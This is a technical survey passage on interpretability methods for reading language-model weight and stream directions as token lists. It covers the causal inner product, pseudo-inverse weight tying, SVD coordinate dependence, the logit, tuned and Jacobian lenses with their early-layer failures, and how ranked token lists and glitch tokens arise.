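Research on whether models represent concepts as directions also needs a way to compare two vectors of the same kind. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews an influential proposal by Park and colleagues (2024). They consider concepts with two values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in one such concept, such as "king" and "queen". A concept has an *unembedding representation* if the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors points in the same direction for every such pair. It has an *embedding representation* if changing the concept in a text, without changing unrelated concepts, always moves the final stream vector in the same direction.

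In the terms of the coordinate test, an unembedding difference transforms like a read direction and a change in the stream transforms like a write direction, so they cannot in general be the same vector. Park and colleagues connect the two with what they call a causal inner product. It should make concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently of each other, such as the gender of a word and the language it is in. Assuming that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at a concrete candidate for two unembedding vectors a and b:

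⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov⁻¹ b,

where Cov is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. Multiplying an unembedding difference by Cov⁻¹ turns it into the matching direction in the stream. One can thus find out which way to push the stream to replace "king" with "queen" from W_U alone. The product also passes the coordinate test, because the change in Cov cancels the change in a and b.

Taking the causal inner product of a read direction v with each token's centred row, w minus the average row, gives nearly the pseudo-inverse reading. Apart from a constant factor, the only change is that the Gram matrix of the centred rows replaces G_U. Centring never changes the ranking in the transpose reading, but it can change the ranking here. In the toy model, the centred scores of (2, 1) are B 0.78, A 0.46, C −0.51 and D −0.73, so A overtakes C. These scores are again amounts of the tokens that add up to (2,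 1), but they now sum to zero, so the direction is a combination of differences between tokens.

The centred version is better for W_U, because adding the same vector to every unembedding row changes no prediction, and only the centred version is unaffected by such a shift. This argument doesn't apply to W_E, because adding a vector to every embedding row does change the residual stream.

For two write directions, the product that passes the test is u₁ᵀ Cov u₂, without the inverse. It measures how closely the two lists W_U u₁ and W_U u₂ vary together across the vocabulary. Using the inverse covariance on vectors taken from the stream would amplify the components that have the least effect on the logits.

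Some evidence favours the causal inner product over the ordinary one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that the unembedding matrix gave no meaningful features until it was whitened. But an autoencoder can also fail on raw vectors because a few large directions dominate its training, so this result doesn't specifically support the theory behind the whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product as a tool. It averages the differences between word pairs, rescales the average to length one, and measures how separable concepts are in two languages.

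Some of the doubts are about the definitions. The definition requires differences between word pairs to be exactly parallel, but real differences are at best roughly so. *Toward a Flexible Framework* identifies two limitations in the definitions and proposes a framework based on maximum likelihood instead. Marconato and colleagues' result adds another difficulty, because differences that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another with the same predictions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Park and colleagues with showing that a suitable inner product unifies three notions of linear representation, but questions whether the general claim should be called a hypothesis. Much of the work it reviews assumes linearity to justify tools such as probes and autoencoders.

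In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random whitened vectors are almost perpendicular. So if independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, this is weak evidence for that inner product, unless related concepts are much less perpendicular or random directions behave differently.

*Concepts Whisper* made a similar comparison for a different property. In all 17 models it tested, concept directions estimated from activations overlapped less than matched random directions with the directions in which the unembedding rows vary most. Directions taken from the vocabulary overlapped more than random in the four models where the paper checked them. An inner product with the inverse covariance gives more weight to the low-variance directions, where activation concepts tend to lie, and less to the high-variance directions, where vocabulary concepts tend to lie.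 If this is right, a pseudo-inverse reading may bring out something that plain inner products miss, but a list of tokens may describe it poorly.

### Training a model so that the readings agree

With a tied matrix W, WG⁻¹ gives the amount of each token that makes up a direction, and W gives the direction's similarity to each token. *Rethinking Weight Tying* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap between the two matrices as a defect of the model. Each token's input vector is its row of W, and its output vector is its row of the pseudo-inverse. Since G can change throughout training, these vectors can diverge, and a stream vector may then be closest to one token by the input vectors and to another by the output vectors.

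Their remedy, pseudo-inverse tying, builds both token matrices from a shared n × d matrix Z, whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and a learned d × d matrix T, which is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues:

W_E = ZT⁻¹, W_U = ZT.

Then W_UᵀW_E = T(ZᵀZ)T⁻¹ = I at every step of training. Training never requires computing a pseudo-inverse, and T adds few parameters because its size doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues rejected periodically recomputing the pseudo-inverse, judging that it would take too much computation and be numerically fragile.

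In such a model, the four stable readings reduce to two. Since G_E = T⁻² and G_U = T², W_E G_E⁻¹ = W_U and W_U G_U⁻¹ = W_E. The tokens that make up a write direction are therefore also the tokens it promotes, with the same scores, and the tokens that excite a detector also make up its read direction. If the toy model kept its matrix W for output and used WG⁻¹ for input, the plain inner products of (2, 1) with the embedding rows would be 0.24, 0.51, 0.33 and −0.16, the same as the pseudo-inverse reading of (2, 1) on the output side.

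Under this constraint, and ignoring the final norm, the direct path from input to output is W_U W_Eᵀ = ZZᵀ, which is as close to the identity as a matrix of rank d can be. This path therefore tends to predict the current token again, and it is symmetric, as in an ordinary tied model, so the layers have to supply the bigram statistics.

This may be part of the reason for the mixed results. Gu and colleagues trained models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When they continued training existing Granite and Qwen3 models, pseudo-inverse tying gave a lower training loss and perplexity than ordinary tying at a similar running time. When they trained from scratch, they found a trade-off between the strict constraint and free optimisation. They also argue that pseudo-inverse tying makes tools such as the logit lens more reliable, and they report near-exact agreement between the two sides.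 But the agreement holds by construction, so it is weak evidence that the token lists describe a component's behaviour any better.

### Singular vectors depend on coordinates too

A change of coordinates S alters a head's singular vectors for the same reason that folding unequal gains does. The head's matrix W_OV becomes S W_OV S⁻¹, which represents the same map, but the singular vectors of the new matrix are generally not the old ones expressed in the new coordinates.

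In the toy model, the head with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has the strongest write direction (1, 0), which gives tokens A, B, C and D the scores 4, 3, 0 and 3. Shrinking the second coordinate of the stream to a third of its size changes the rows of the head's matrix to (2, 6) and (1/3, −1). Its strongest write direction, translated back into the old coordinates, is then about (0.99, −0.40), and the scores are 4.0, 2.6, −0.4 and 3.4. B and D were tied, but D now scores well above B, even though the head and the rest of the model do the same thing as before.

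One can avoid this by applying the SVD to the output-value table W_U W_OV W_Eᵀ, which does not depend on the coordinates at all. Its singular vectors are lists of n numbers, one per token, so they need no further map. For GPT-2 the table would take up about 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, but nobody has to build it. A QR factorisation writes each token matrix as a product

W_U = Q_U R_U, W_E = Q_E R_E,

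in which Q_U and Q_E have n rows and d perpendicular columns of length one, and R_U and R_E are d × d. The table is then

Q_U (R_U W_OV R_Eᵀ) Q_Eᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only d × d. Suppose its SVD has left singular vectors p₁, p₂, …, right singular vectors q₁, q₂, … and singular values s₁, s₂, …. The table then has the same singular values, with output lists Q_U p₁, Q_U p₂, … and input lists Q_E q₁, Q_E q₂, …. The factorisations are needed only once per model, because all heads share the same token matrices. Solving R_U u = p and R_E v = q gives the corresponding directions in the stream. The lists are then W_U u and W_E v, the readings that passed the coordinate test. The write directions are usually not perpendicular in the stream.

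For the same head in the untied toy model, the singular values of the table are about 60.6 and 8.7. For A, B, C and D in that order, the stronger piece has the output list 0.69, 0.49, −0.02 and 0.54, and the input list 0.77, 0.19, 0.57 and −0.19. So the head mostly responds to A and C in the text and raises the scores of A, D and B. Shrinking or rotating the stream would not change these numbers.

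This version has its own arbitrary choices. It counts all tokens equally, so rare fragments and strings influence the result as much as common words, and tokens with long vectors influence it more. Weighting the rows by token frequency or centring W_U first would change the lists. The token matrices also have to include the gains of the final norm and the head's input norm before the factorisation.

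The table also covers only direct effects of one token on another. If a head writes along directions that W_U maps to nearly zero, for example to mark a position for a later head, the table shows almost nothing, while the SVD of W_OV can still give such a direction a large singular value. The ordinary SVD is also defensible in models with layer norm, because their exact symmetries preserve lengths and right angles, and so preserve the singular vectors of the folded matrix. It is better for finding what a head moves around in the stream, while the table is better for finding which tokens the head connects.

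## Why readings fail in early layers, and maps that account for later layers

Every map so far compares a direction with the token vectors as if later layers left it unchanged. That assumption is nearly true for components in the last few layers, but the token lists for early components are often meaningless. In GPT-2 medium, the share of singular directions that Millidge and Black could interpret fell almost steadily towards the first layers. Later layers may have changed the vector, or a few large coordinates may outweigh the rest. The direction may also never have represented a word, in which case no map can produce a meaningful list.

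### Small changes across many layers

What a layer adds to the stream depends on what the stream already contains. If a component adds a small vector δ, the next layer passes δ on and also changes its own output by about D₁δ, where the matrix D₁ is the derivative of that layer's output with respect to its input. After two layers, the effect of δ is

(I + D₂)(I + D₁)δ = δ + D₁δ + D₂δ + D₂D₁δ.

The transpose reading of a write direction keeps only the first term, which the residual connections carry to the output. With m later layers there are 2^m terms, so the first can be a small part of the total even if each layer changes little.

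Suppose each later layer in the toy model adds a vector a tenth as long as the current one and at right angles to it. Each layer then turns the vector by about 5.7 degrees, and sixteen layers turn it by about 91 degrees, which we can treat as a quarter turn. The matrix J for a quarter turn sends (2, 1) to (−1, 2), and the scores with the tied matrix W become −4 for A, −1 for B, 2 for C and −5 for D. The order changes from A, B, D, C under the transpose reading to C, B, A, D, which moves C from last to first.

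Belrose and colleagues' 2023 tuned-lens paper gives evidence that something like this happens in real models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) summarises it as finding that the covariance of the stream vectors differs more between two layers the further apart the layers are. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT. The drift in covariance fits the idea that later layers rotate and amplify earlier content. It would also arise if later layers simply added new content and left the old where it was, so we can't use it to tell how far any single direction moves.

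The first term does not vanish, though. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) took a word's row of W_U, scaled it to the length of the stream vector at the last token, and added it there in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. When they added it at layer 6 to 8 or later, depending on the task, the word became the model's top prediction for at least 90% of the items. So a vector that lies along a token's unembedding row can survive more than 25 layers. The added vector was as long as the stream vector, presumably far longer than what one neuron writes, but the result makes it unlikely that later layers scramble everything. Many early components probably don't write along unembedding rows at all.

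### A few very large coordinates

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer stream vectors have heavy-tailed outlier features and a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A coordinate that is this large for nearly every input can dominate the reading of any stream vector.

Suppose the toy stream always contains (10, 0) at some layer. If a component adds (2, 1), the reading of the sum (12, 1) is A 48, B 37, D 35, C 1. If it adds the opposite vector, the sum is (8, −1) and the reading is A 32, B 25, D 23, C −1. Token A leads both lists, although the component added opposite vectors. This may partly explain why the logit lens favours certain tokens.

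A direction taken from the weights doesn't include the fixed part of the stream, so its reading avoids this problem. But the direction can still have a large entry in an outlier coordinate, and its token list then mostly reflects one column of W_U. Setting that entry to zero and reading the direction again shows whether this has happened. The problem is harder to see in directions that a component reads from. A detector with a weight of only 0.01 on a coordinate whose value is 1,000 gets an input of 10 from it, and W_E v doesn't show this if a layer after the embedding produced that value.

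### Directions that name no word

Some components mark a position in a sentence or keep track of syntax. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens and used it to study Anthropic's Claude models. The lens could express only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features as a few words. The others were mostly low-level syntactic and bookkeeping features.

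They also showed that a model can use a property without its name appearing in any reading. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that broke off where an adjective had to follow, and placed one of two questions before it. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readings of the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the readings at three positions. These readings come from the middle layers, so they don't show how common such unreadable content is in early layers.

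In GPT-2 Small, neurons in the first MLP layer help re-encode each token for later layers, so their output weights need not resemble any row of W_U.

### The tuned lens

To correct for drift, Belrose and colleagues trained one affine map per layer, consisting of a d × d matrix A and a vector b. Training adjusts A and b until W_U norm(Ah + b) gives nearly the same next-token distribution as the complete model, where h is the stream vector at that layer and norm is the final norm.

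If a component adds a·u to h, where u is its write direction, then Ah + b changes by a·Au. The reading of u therefore uses only A, which becomes an extra factor in the middle matrix M. Including b would be the same mistake as passing a bare direction through a whole layer norm.

In early layers, the linear part of the tuned lens, A, may do almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues compared each token's vector under the logit lens and under A in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the first third of the model. When they removed b, the difference between the two lenses' predictions almost disappeared. They conclude that A is effectively the identity there and that the tuned lens predicts better only because b shifts every prediction in the same way regardless of the input. For a weight direction in those layers, the tuned lens would give nearly the transpose reading.

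Their main objection is that in the middle layers, the tuned lens tends to show the model's eventual output instead of the intermediate steps. In one prompt, the model has to identify Mars from a description and then give its colour, red. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens's training objective is correlational, so the map may use any sign that the answer will be "red", including signs that don't cause it.

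For example, suppose the second coordinate of the stream always equals the first but has no effect on the output. A fitted map can split the effect between the two coordinates in any proportion, because every split predicts the output equally well. If it assigns any of the effect to the second coordinate, a component that writes only to that coordinate will get a list of promoted tokens, although it promotes nothing.

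### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues use the derivative of the model itself instead of a trained map. Take a prompt, a layer ℓ and a position t. If the stream vector h_ℓ,t changes slightly, the final stream vector h_final,t′ changes too, at position t and possibly, through attention, at every later position t′. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is the d × d matrix of these rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j tells how much coordinate i of the final vector changes per unit of change in coordinate j at layer ℓ. The lens matrix is the average

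J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text that resembles pretraining data.

The average over t′ includes what a vector makes the model more likely to output later, as well as at the next token. The average over prompts is meant to isolate the vector's general tendency to promote certain words, because the derivative in a single prompt also includes effects specific to that prompt.

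To read a stream vector, one computes W_U norm(J_ℓ h). For a write direction, the norm's gains and mean subtraction go between the two matrices, as before, and the ranking comes from

W_U diag(g) P J_ℓ u,

where J_ℓ belongs to the stream just after the component has written. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) groups the product the other way, as Jᵀ times the gains times a token's row of W_U, which gives one vector per token at layer ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues leave out the gains when they define these token vectors as the rows of W_U J_ℓ, and call them J-lens vectors.

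The logit lens is the special case J_ℓ = I. The quarter turn in the toy model is another possible J_ℓ, and it ranks C first for the direction (2, 1). Applying J_ℓ to a stream vector, or to a direction that a component writes, gives the tokens that its presence in the stream tends to promote through the later layers, on average over contexts.

This map also works if a model rotates its vectors at every layer, which would turn the logit lens output into gibberish. If an invertible matrix S changes the stream's coordinates at layer ℓ, the write direction u becomes Su and the average derivative J_ℓ becomes J_ℓS⁻¹. Their product is still J_ℓu, so the list of tokens stays the same.

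The cancellation fails for a read direction, which becomes S⁻ᵀv, unless S is a rotation or reflection. J_ℓ describes what later layers do with a vector in the stream, while a read direction is what a component compares the stream with. For read directions, the corresponding problem is how earlier layers transform the tokens before they reach the component.

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in Gemma 3 4B on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29, while the lower layers gave tentative continuations such as "been" and "not". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, and the readings changed to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

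### Fitting the matrix, and its variants

One backward pass gives one row of J_ℓ for every layer at once. For row i, the pass starts with a one in coordinate i of the final vector at every position. Later positions can't influence earlier ones, so the gradient that arrives at position t is the sum of the derivatives over all t′ ≥ t, and averaging it over t gives the row. Gemma 2 2B has d = 2,304, so it needs 2,304 backward passes per prompt, or 2.3 million for 1,000 prompts, though in practice they run in batches.

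Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted the lens at all 63 layers below the final one in Qwen3.6-27B in about three hours, using at most three Nvidia B200 GPUs. Fewer than 1,000 prompts may be enough. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains.

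*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses random vectors in place of the d one-hot vectors. It draws c from a standard normal distribution and backpropagates it from the final stream vector, which gives g = J_ℓᵀc at layer ℓ. Since the average of ccᵀ is the identity, the average of gcᵀ is J_ℓᵀ. The estimate is noisy, and with fewer than d random vectors in total it can't have full rank, so some directions would get no reading.

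Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, this changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor and does not affect the rankings. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which act as attention sinks and have unusual statistics.

Gurnee and colleagues tried several other recipes:

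| Choice | Alternatives | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Where the derivative ends | the last layer or the one before it | the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readings |
| Later positions | the current position only, or later positions only | separates what a vector promotes now from what it makes available later |
| Attention | let the pattern respond, or hold it fixed | a fixed pattern keeps what heads move and drops changes in where they attend |
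| Averaging | mean or median, with or without outliers | some prompts have extremely large derivatives |

The results were similar across recipes. Ending at the second-to-last layer with a mean gave slightly better readings and was the default in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. Holding attention fixed sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect. For weight directions, the choice of positions probably deserves more care, because the version for the current position alone is closest to what W_U u measures.

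### How the lenses compare

In their appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compare the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the input nor the answer. A lens succeeds on a prompt if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer, and the final score combines results for many values of k.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step questions and word associations, but substantial on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector for the hidden concept from the stream changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors, so its better lists reflect something the model uses.

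The order reverses when the test is how well each lens predicts the model's next token. The tuned lens does best because it is trained for this, and the Jacobian lens does worst, behind even the logit lens in most layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction desirable, since a direction that predicts the answer early may not be one the model computes with.

This may explain a negative result on GPT-2. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. At layer 0, the logit lens had a rank of 43 and the Jacobian lens 2,759, where lower is better. Part of both scores came from the bias of the final norm, which correlated at 0.656 with the log frequency of tokens, but the Jacobian lens still did worse after the author subtracted this bias. If the score measured next-token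 prediction, as the post's discussion suggests, the result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. It doesn't show whether the advantage on hidden concepts extends to a model as small as GPT-2.

They also compared the lenses with one another at each depth of Sonnet 4.5, measured as a percentage of its layers.

| Depth | Agreement between the lenses |
|---|---|
| 0–33% | Top tokens almost never agree. Logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors for the same token are nearly parallel, and Jacobian-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to both. |
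| 38–58% | The cosine between Jacobian-lens and logit-lens vectors climbs from near 0 to about 0.7, but top tokens still differ. |
| 62–92% | Logit-lens readings converge towards those of the Jacobian lens, and the tuned lens stays apart. |
| Last few layers | All three give the next token. |

Zahedi and colleagues found a slower change in Gemma 3 4B. The average cosine between the logit-lens and Jacobian-lens vectors for the same word was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. The two vectors also suited different interventions. At the last token, the Jacobian-lens vector made its word the top prediction for most items only from layers 22 to 30, far later than the logit-lens vector did. But when they replaced one country with another at the country's own token to change the answer about its capital, Jacobian-lens vectors succeeded for 73% of pairs at layer 20 and logit-lens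 vectors for 2%.

For an early write direction u, W_U u and W_U J u can give different token lists and both be correct. The first list shows what the vector promotes if later layers don't process it, and the second shows what it promotes on average after they do.

### The first third of the model

Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens gives noisy and largely uninterpretable readings in roughly the first third of the model, before about 38% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. As evidence, they measured the excess kurtosis of the token scores, which is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the rest. It stayed near zero through the first third, then rose, and fell again in the last few layers.

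The rows of W_U J_ℓ also collapse into a small subspace in the early layers, which makes weights harder to read. In the extreme case, J has rank one. Suppose that in the toy model J = pqᵀ with p = (1, 2) and q = (1, 1). The direction (2, 1) becomes (3, 6), which gives B 15, A 12, C 6 and D 3. The very different direction (−1, 3) becomes (2, 4), which gives B 10, A 8, C 4 and D 2. Every direction gives the order B, A, C, D or its reverse, unless it is perpendicular to q, in which case every score is zero. So when many unrelated early neurons have similar token lists, the lens can be the cause.

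Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. The lens may be degenerate at these depths and miss content that is there, or the early stream may contain no linearly accessible content that the model could put into words and that affects what it does.

They tested, without using the lens, whether the boundary matters in the model's computation. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, and increased α from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the stream vector had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A.

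In the early layers, the position on this line changed smoothly with α. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one end until α reached a threshold, then jumped to the other, as if the model represented only one country. Similarly, an unmixed country name ranked high in the lens output after a few layers, but an evenly mixed one ranked high only from about 38% of the depth.

So something changes in the model at the depth where the readings improve, which is evidence that the boundary isn't purely an artefact. But the experiment tests when a model settles an ambiguity, not whether early layers contain content it could express. Unmixed names were readable before the boundary, and Zahedi and colleagues found that Gemma's Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at its own token from layer 1.

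The tuned lens is close to the identity in early layers, which gives some support to the second explanation. It could have learned to use any linear information about the next token, but it relied on a constant. However, concepts that the model might need only for later words would not necessarily help predict the next one.

Wang and Reid provide a case where the first explanation is correct. Ouro-2.6B runs the same 48 layers four times. A Jacobian lens aimed at its final output gave only punctuation throughout the first three runs, although lenses aimed at the end of each run gave meaningful content from the second run onwards. On the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they confirmed that the concept *Italy* was present in both the second and the third run, but the average Jacobian between the two runs did not carry the concept from one to the other. Ouro is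 unusual because it is trained to predict the next token from the state at the end of every run, so the result shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not that it occurs in the early layers of ordinary models.

### Why an average Jacobian carries information at all

Ostrow and colleagues found that, in four language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian differed from those of a typical individual Jacobian. Wang and Reid attribute this to differences between prompts. Jacobians from different prompts agree near the output, but over tens of layers they send the same vector in different directions, which mostly cancel in the average. In Qwen3.6-27B, 39 layers before the target, the average Jacobian was so weak that the transported state gave the final top token only 2% of the time. The average Jacobian still carried *Italy* to the target in the riddle, so a few meaningful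 directions evidently survive the cancellation.

Ostrow and colleagues give an exact formula for what survives. For a direction v of length one,

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

Here a(v) is the average length of the response to v over contexts and later positions. The factor ρ_τ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that length that remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts. The averaged response to a direction is large if the direction's effects are large, steady over the following tokens and similar from one text to the next. The formula doesn't depend on how much of the variance of the stream vectors the direction explains.

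A document's topic is steady in this sense, while Ostrow and colleagues give word type as an example of a feature that changes quickly. The default lens's design therefore suppresses some syntactic directions, so their absence from its readings is weak evidence that they do nothing. Ostrow and colleagues' variants of the lens, which weight later positions by an oscillating factor, pick out these faster patterns instead.

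*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the average Jacobian to linear regression. If the stream vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best linear fit. For f(x) = x³ and a standard normal x, the average derivative is the average of 3x², which is 3, and the regression slope is the average of x⁴, also 3. The two can differ for other distributions. If x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the derivative is 3 at both points, but the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1) has slope 1.

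Yan and colleagues use this to explain why readings fail in early layers. One error arises because the rest of the model is not linear, and another because the stream vectors aren't normally distributed. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer approached the output. Ostrow and colleagues object that stream vectors are notoriously far from normal. Yan and colleagues do count this as a source of error, but their formula for the total error adds a squared error in the output vector to a squared difference between two matrices, which are different kinds of quantity. If the average derivative and the regression slope disagree, the regression isn't necessarily the better map, because it includes correlations that the derivative is meant to exclude.

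Their measurements of which positions matter are more directly useful. A small share of the pairs of positions accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. In many of these pairs, t and t′ are the same or close together, and others involve a few positions that affect, or are affected by, many other positions. The lens recovered hidden concepts significantly better when they fitted it only on the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians.

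### Directions that matter only in rare contexts

The average Jacobian includes contexts in which the component never writes its direction. Suppose that in the toy model the later layers leave the stream unchanged in 99% of contexts and perform the quarter turn in the remaining 1%. The average Jacobian sends (2, 1) to (1.97, 1.01), and the reading is A 7.88, B 6.92, D 4.90, C 1.01, the same order as without any correction. If the neuron that writes (2, 1) fires only in that 1%, the correct order is C, B, A, D, so the reading is wrong whenever the neuron fires.

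Averaging can also hide an effect through cancellation. If a direction promotes a token in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. Zahedi and colleagues found something similar for words with several meanings. On antonym and translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, the lens applied at a word's own token in layer 4 ranked that word only about 200th, and words with more senses in WordNet ranked lower. Their explanation is that the average keeps the effects a word has consistently, and a word like "flat", with 24 senses, has few of these until context selects one sense. The information was already in the stream, since replacing the whole stream vector with another word's changed the answer in 80 to 88% of cases.

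Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, found that the singular values of the average Jacobian fall off quickly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They caution that the directions with small singular values, which they call quiet, may still matter in particular contexts. The quiet directions of J_ℓ also differ from the subspace that W_U nearly maps to zero, because a direction's effect can be weakened anywhere between layer ℓ and the output.

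The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, takes on both the mixing of contexts and the noise in the derivatives. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who used it to read weight differences, describe how it works. For each layer, a clustering algorithm sorts the stream vectors into eight groups of similar ones. The Jacobian is then averaged within each group, and the final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight averages,

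J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + … + w₈J₈.

Training sets the weights so that the lens outputs the hidden step in a set of labelled questions. For the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should output "heart". The derivatives come from a modified backward pass based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps errors from building up in the normalisation steps and gated MLP layers.

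J⁺⁺ is still a single matrix per layer, so reading a direction takes no more computation than before. But the weights can be negative, so J⁺⁺ is no longer an average effect over any set of contexts. It is partly a trained map again, and it favours directions that lead to the kind of one-word concept in its training questions. With only eight weights per layer, it has little room to memorise answers. Its readings are probably better at naming concepts, but harder to justify as a description of what a component causes.

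The modified backward pass is also used on its own, as the R-lens. *R-Lens Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* reports clearer readings in early layers, including concepts that the ordinary Jacobian lens misses. If this holds up, the ordinary lens causes at least part of the failure in early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, compared the two lenses on its own task and found that the R-lens did no better in early layers, so the gain seems to depend on what one looks for.

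Eight groups are still a coarse division for weight readings. If a neuron fires at one position in a thousand, the positions where it fires will usually be grouped with many where it doesn't. A more faithful map for such a neuron would average J_ℓu only over the positions where it fires, weighted by its activation. This requires text that activates the neuron and a separate average for each neuron, so it loses the convenience of reading directions from the weights alone.

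## From token scores to a ranked list

Every map produces 50,257 scores for a single direction in GPT-2, one for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually print only twenty or thirty of these tokens, and which ones they print depends on a few more choices besides the map.

### Inner product or cosine

The inner product of a direction and a token vector is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The direction's length is the same for every token, so ranking by inner product differs from ranking by cosine only because token vectors differ in length. In the tied toy model, (2, 1) scores 8 with A and 7 with B. A has length 4 and B has length 3.16, so dividing by token length gives 2.00 for A and 2.21 for B, which ranks B first.

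The inner product is the right score for finding what a write direction makes the model output, because the model itself computes it. A token with a long row in W_U gains more from the same write. Cosine similarity measures only how closely a token's vector aligns with the write direction, regardless of length.

Cosines also depend on whether the middle matrix M is applied to the direction or to the token vectors. W(Mx) and (WM)x contain the same inner products but give different cosines, because the cosine divides by the length of the original token vector in the first case and the transformed one in the second. With the M that triples the second coordinate, the first version gives the order C, B, A, D and the second gives B, A, C, D. Centring W_U can also reorder cosines, because it changes the lengths of the rows, but it cannot reorder inner products.

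### Which end of the list, and how much of it

For a neuron that is mostly either inactive or positive, the top of W_U u lists the tokens it promotes and the bottom lists those it suppresses, so printing only the top can miss what the neuron does. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which studied GPT-2 medium models trained from five random seeds, describes neurons that lower the scores of one coherent group of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One of them lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress, so the bottom of the list also gives a clue to when they fire. Neurons that promote a group become more common from about the middle of the model, with a sudden shift towards suppression at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

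Other neurons split the vocabulary in two. One raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't. Its top twenty tokens would be an arbitrary set of words, and hardly anyone could guess the rule from them, but a plot of all the scores, grouped by whether the token begins with a space, makes it obvious.

The scores have no natural cutoff for the list. Dar and colleagues' keep-k test measured how many entries preserve an inner product, not how many a reader should trust. If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 50,257 would typically lie about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and the thirtieth about 3.2. Printing each score in standard deviations from the mean next to its token therefore helps show which entries stand out. A longer list also gives the reader more chances to find a theme, so it needs a stricter criterion for accepting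 one.

### Why the same odd tokens keep appearing

Millidge and Black thought that the tokens listed for the first singular vector of one head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium were the model's rarest. A reader later spotted "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon" in the list, both by then known to be very infrequent tokens.

Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and on less text. The usual algorithm repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces and keeps the intermediate results as tokens. GPT-2 therefore has a token, "TheNitrome", that hardly ever appeared in its training data. It is a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

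Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain why the vectors of these tokens are unusual. Each training step changes every row of W_U. If f is the normalised final stream vector and p is the probability the model gave a wrong token, the basic update moves that token's row by a small multiple of −p f. A token that is never the right answer gets only such updates, so its row drifts away from the average final vector. The rows of all such tokens therefore end up pointing in a similar direction. A write direction with a large component along this shared direction raises all their scores together, and the opposite write direction puts them all at the bottom of the list.

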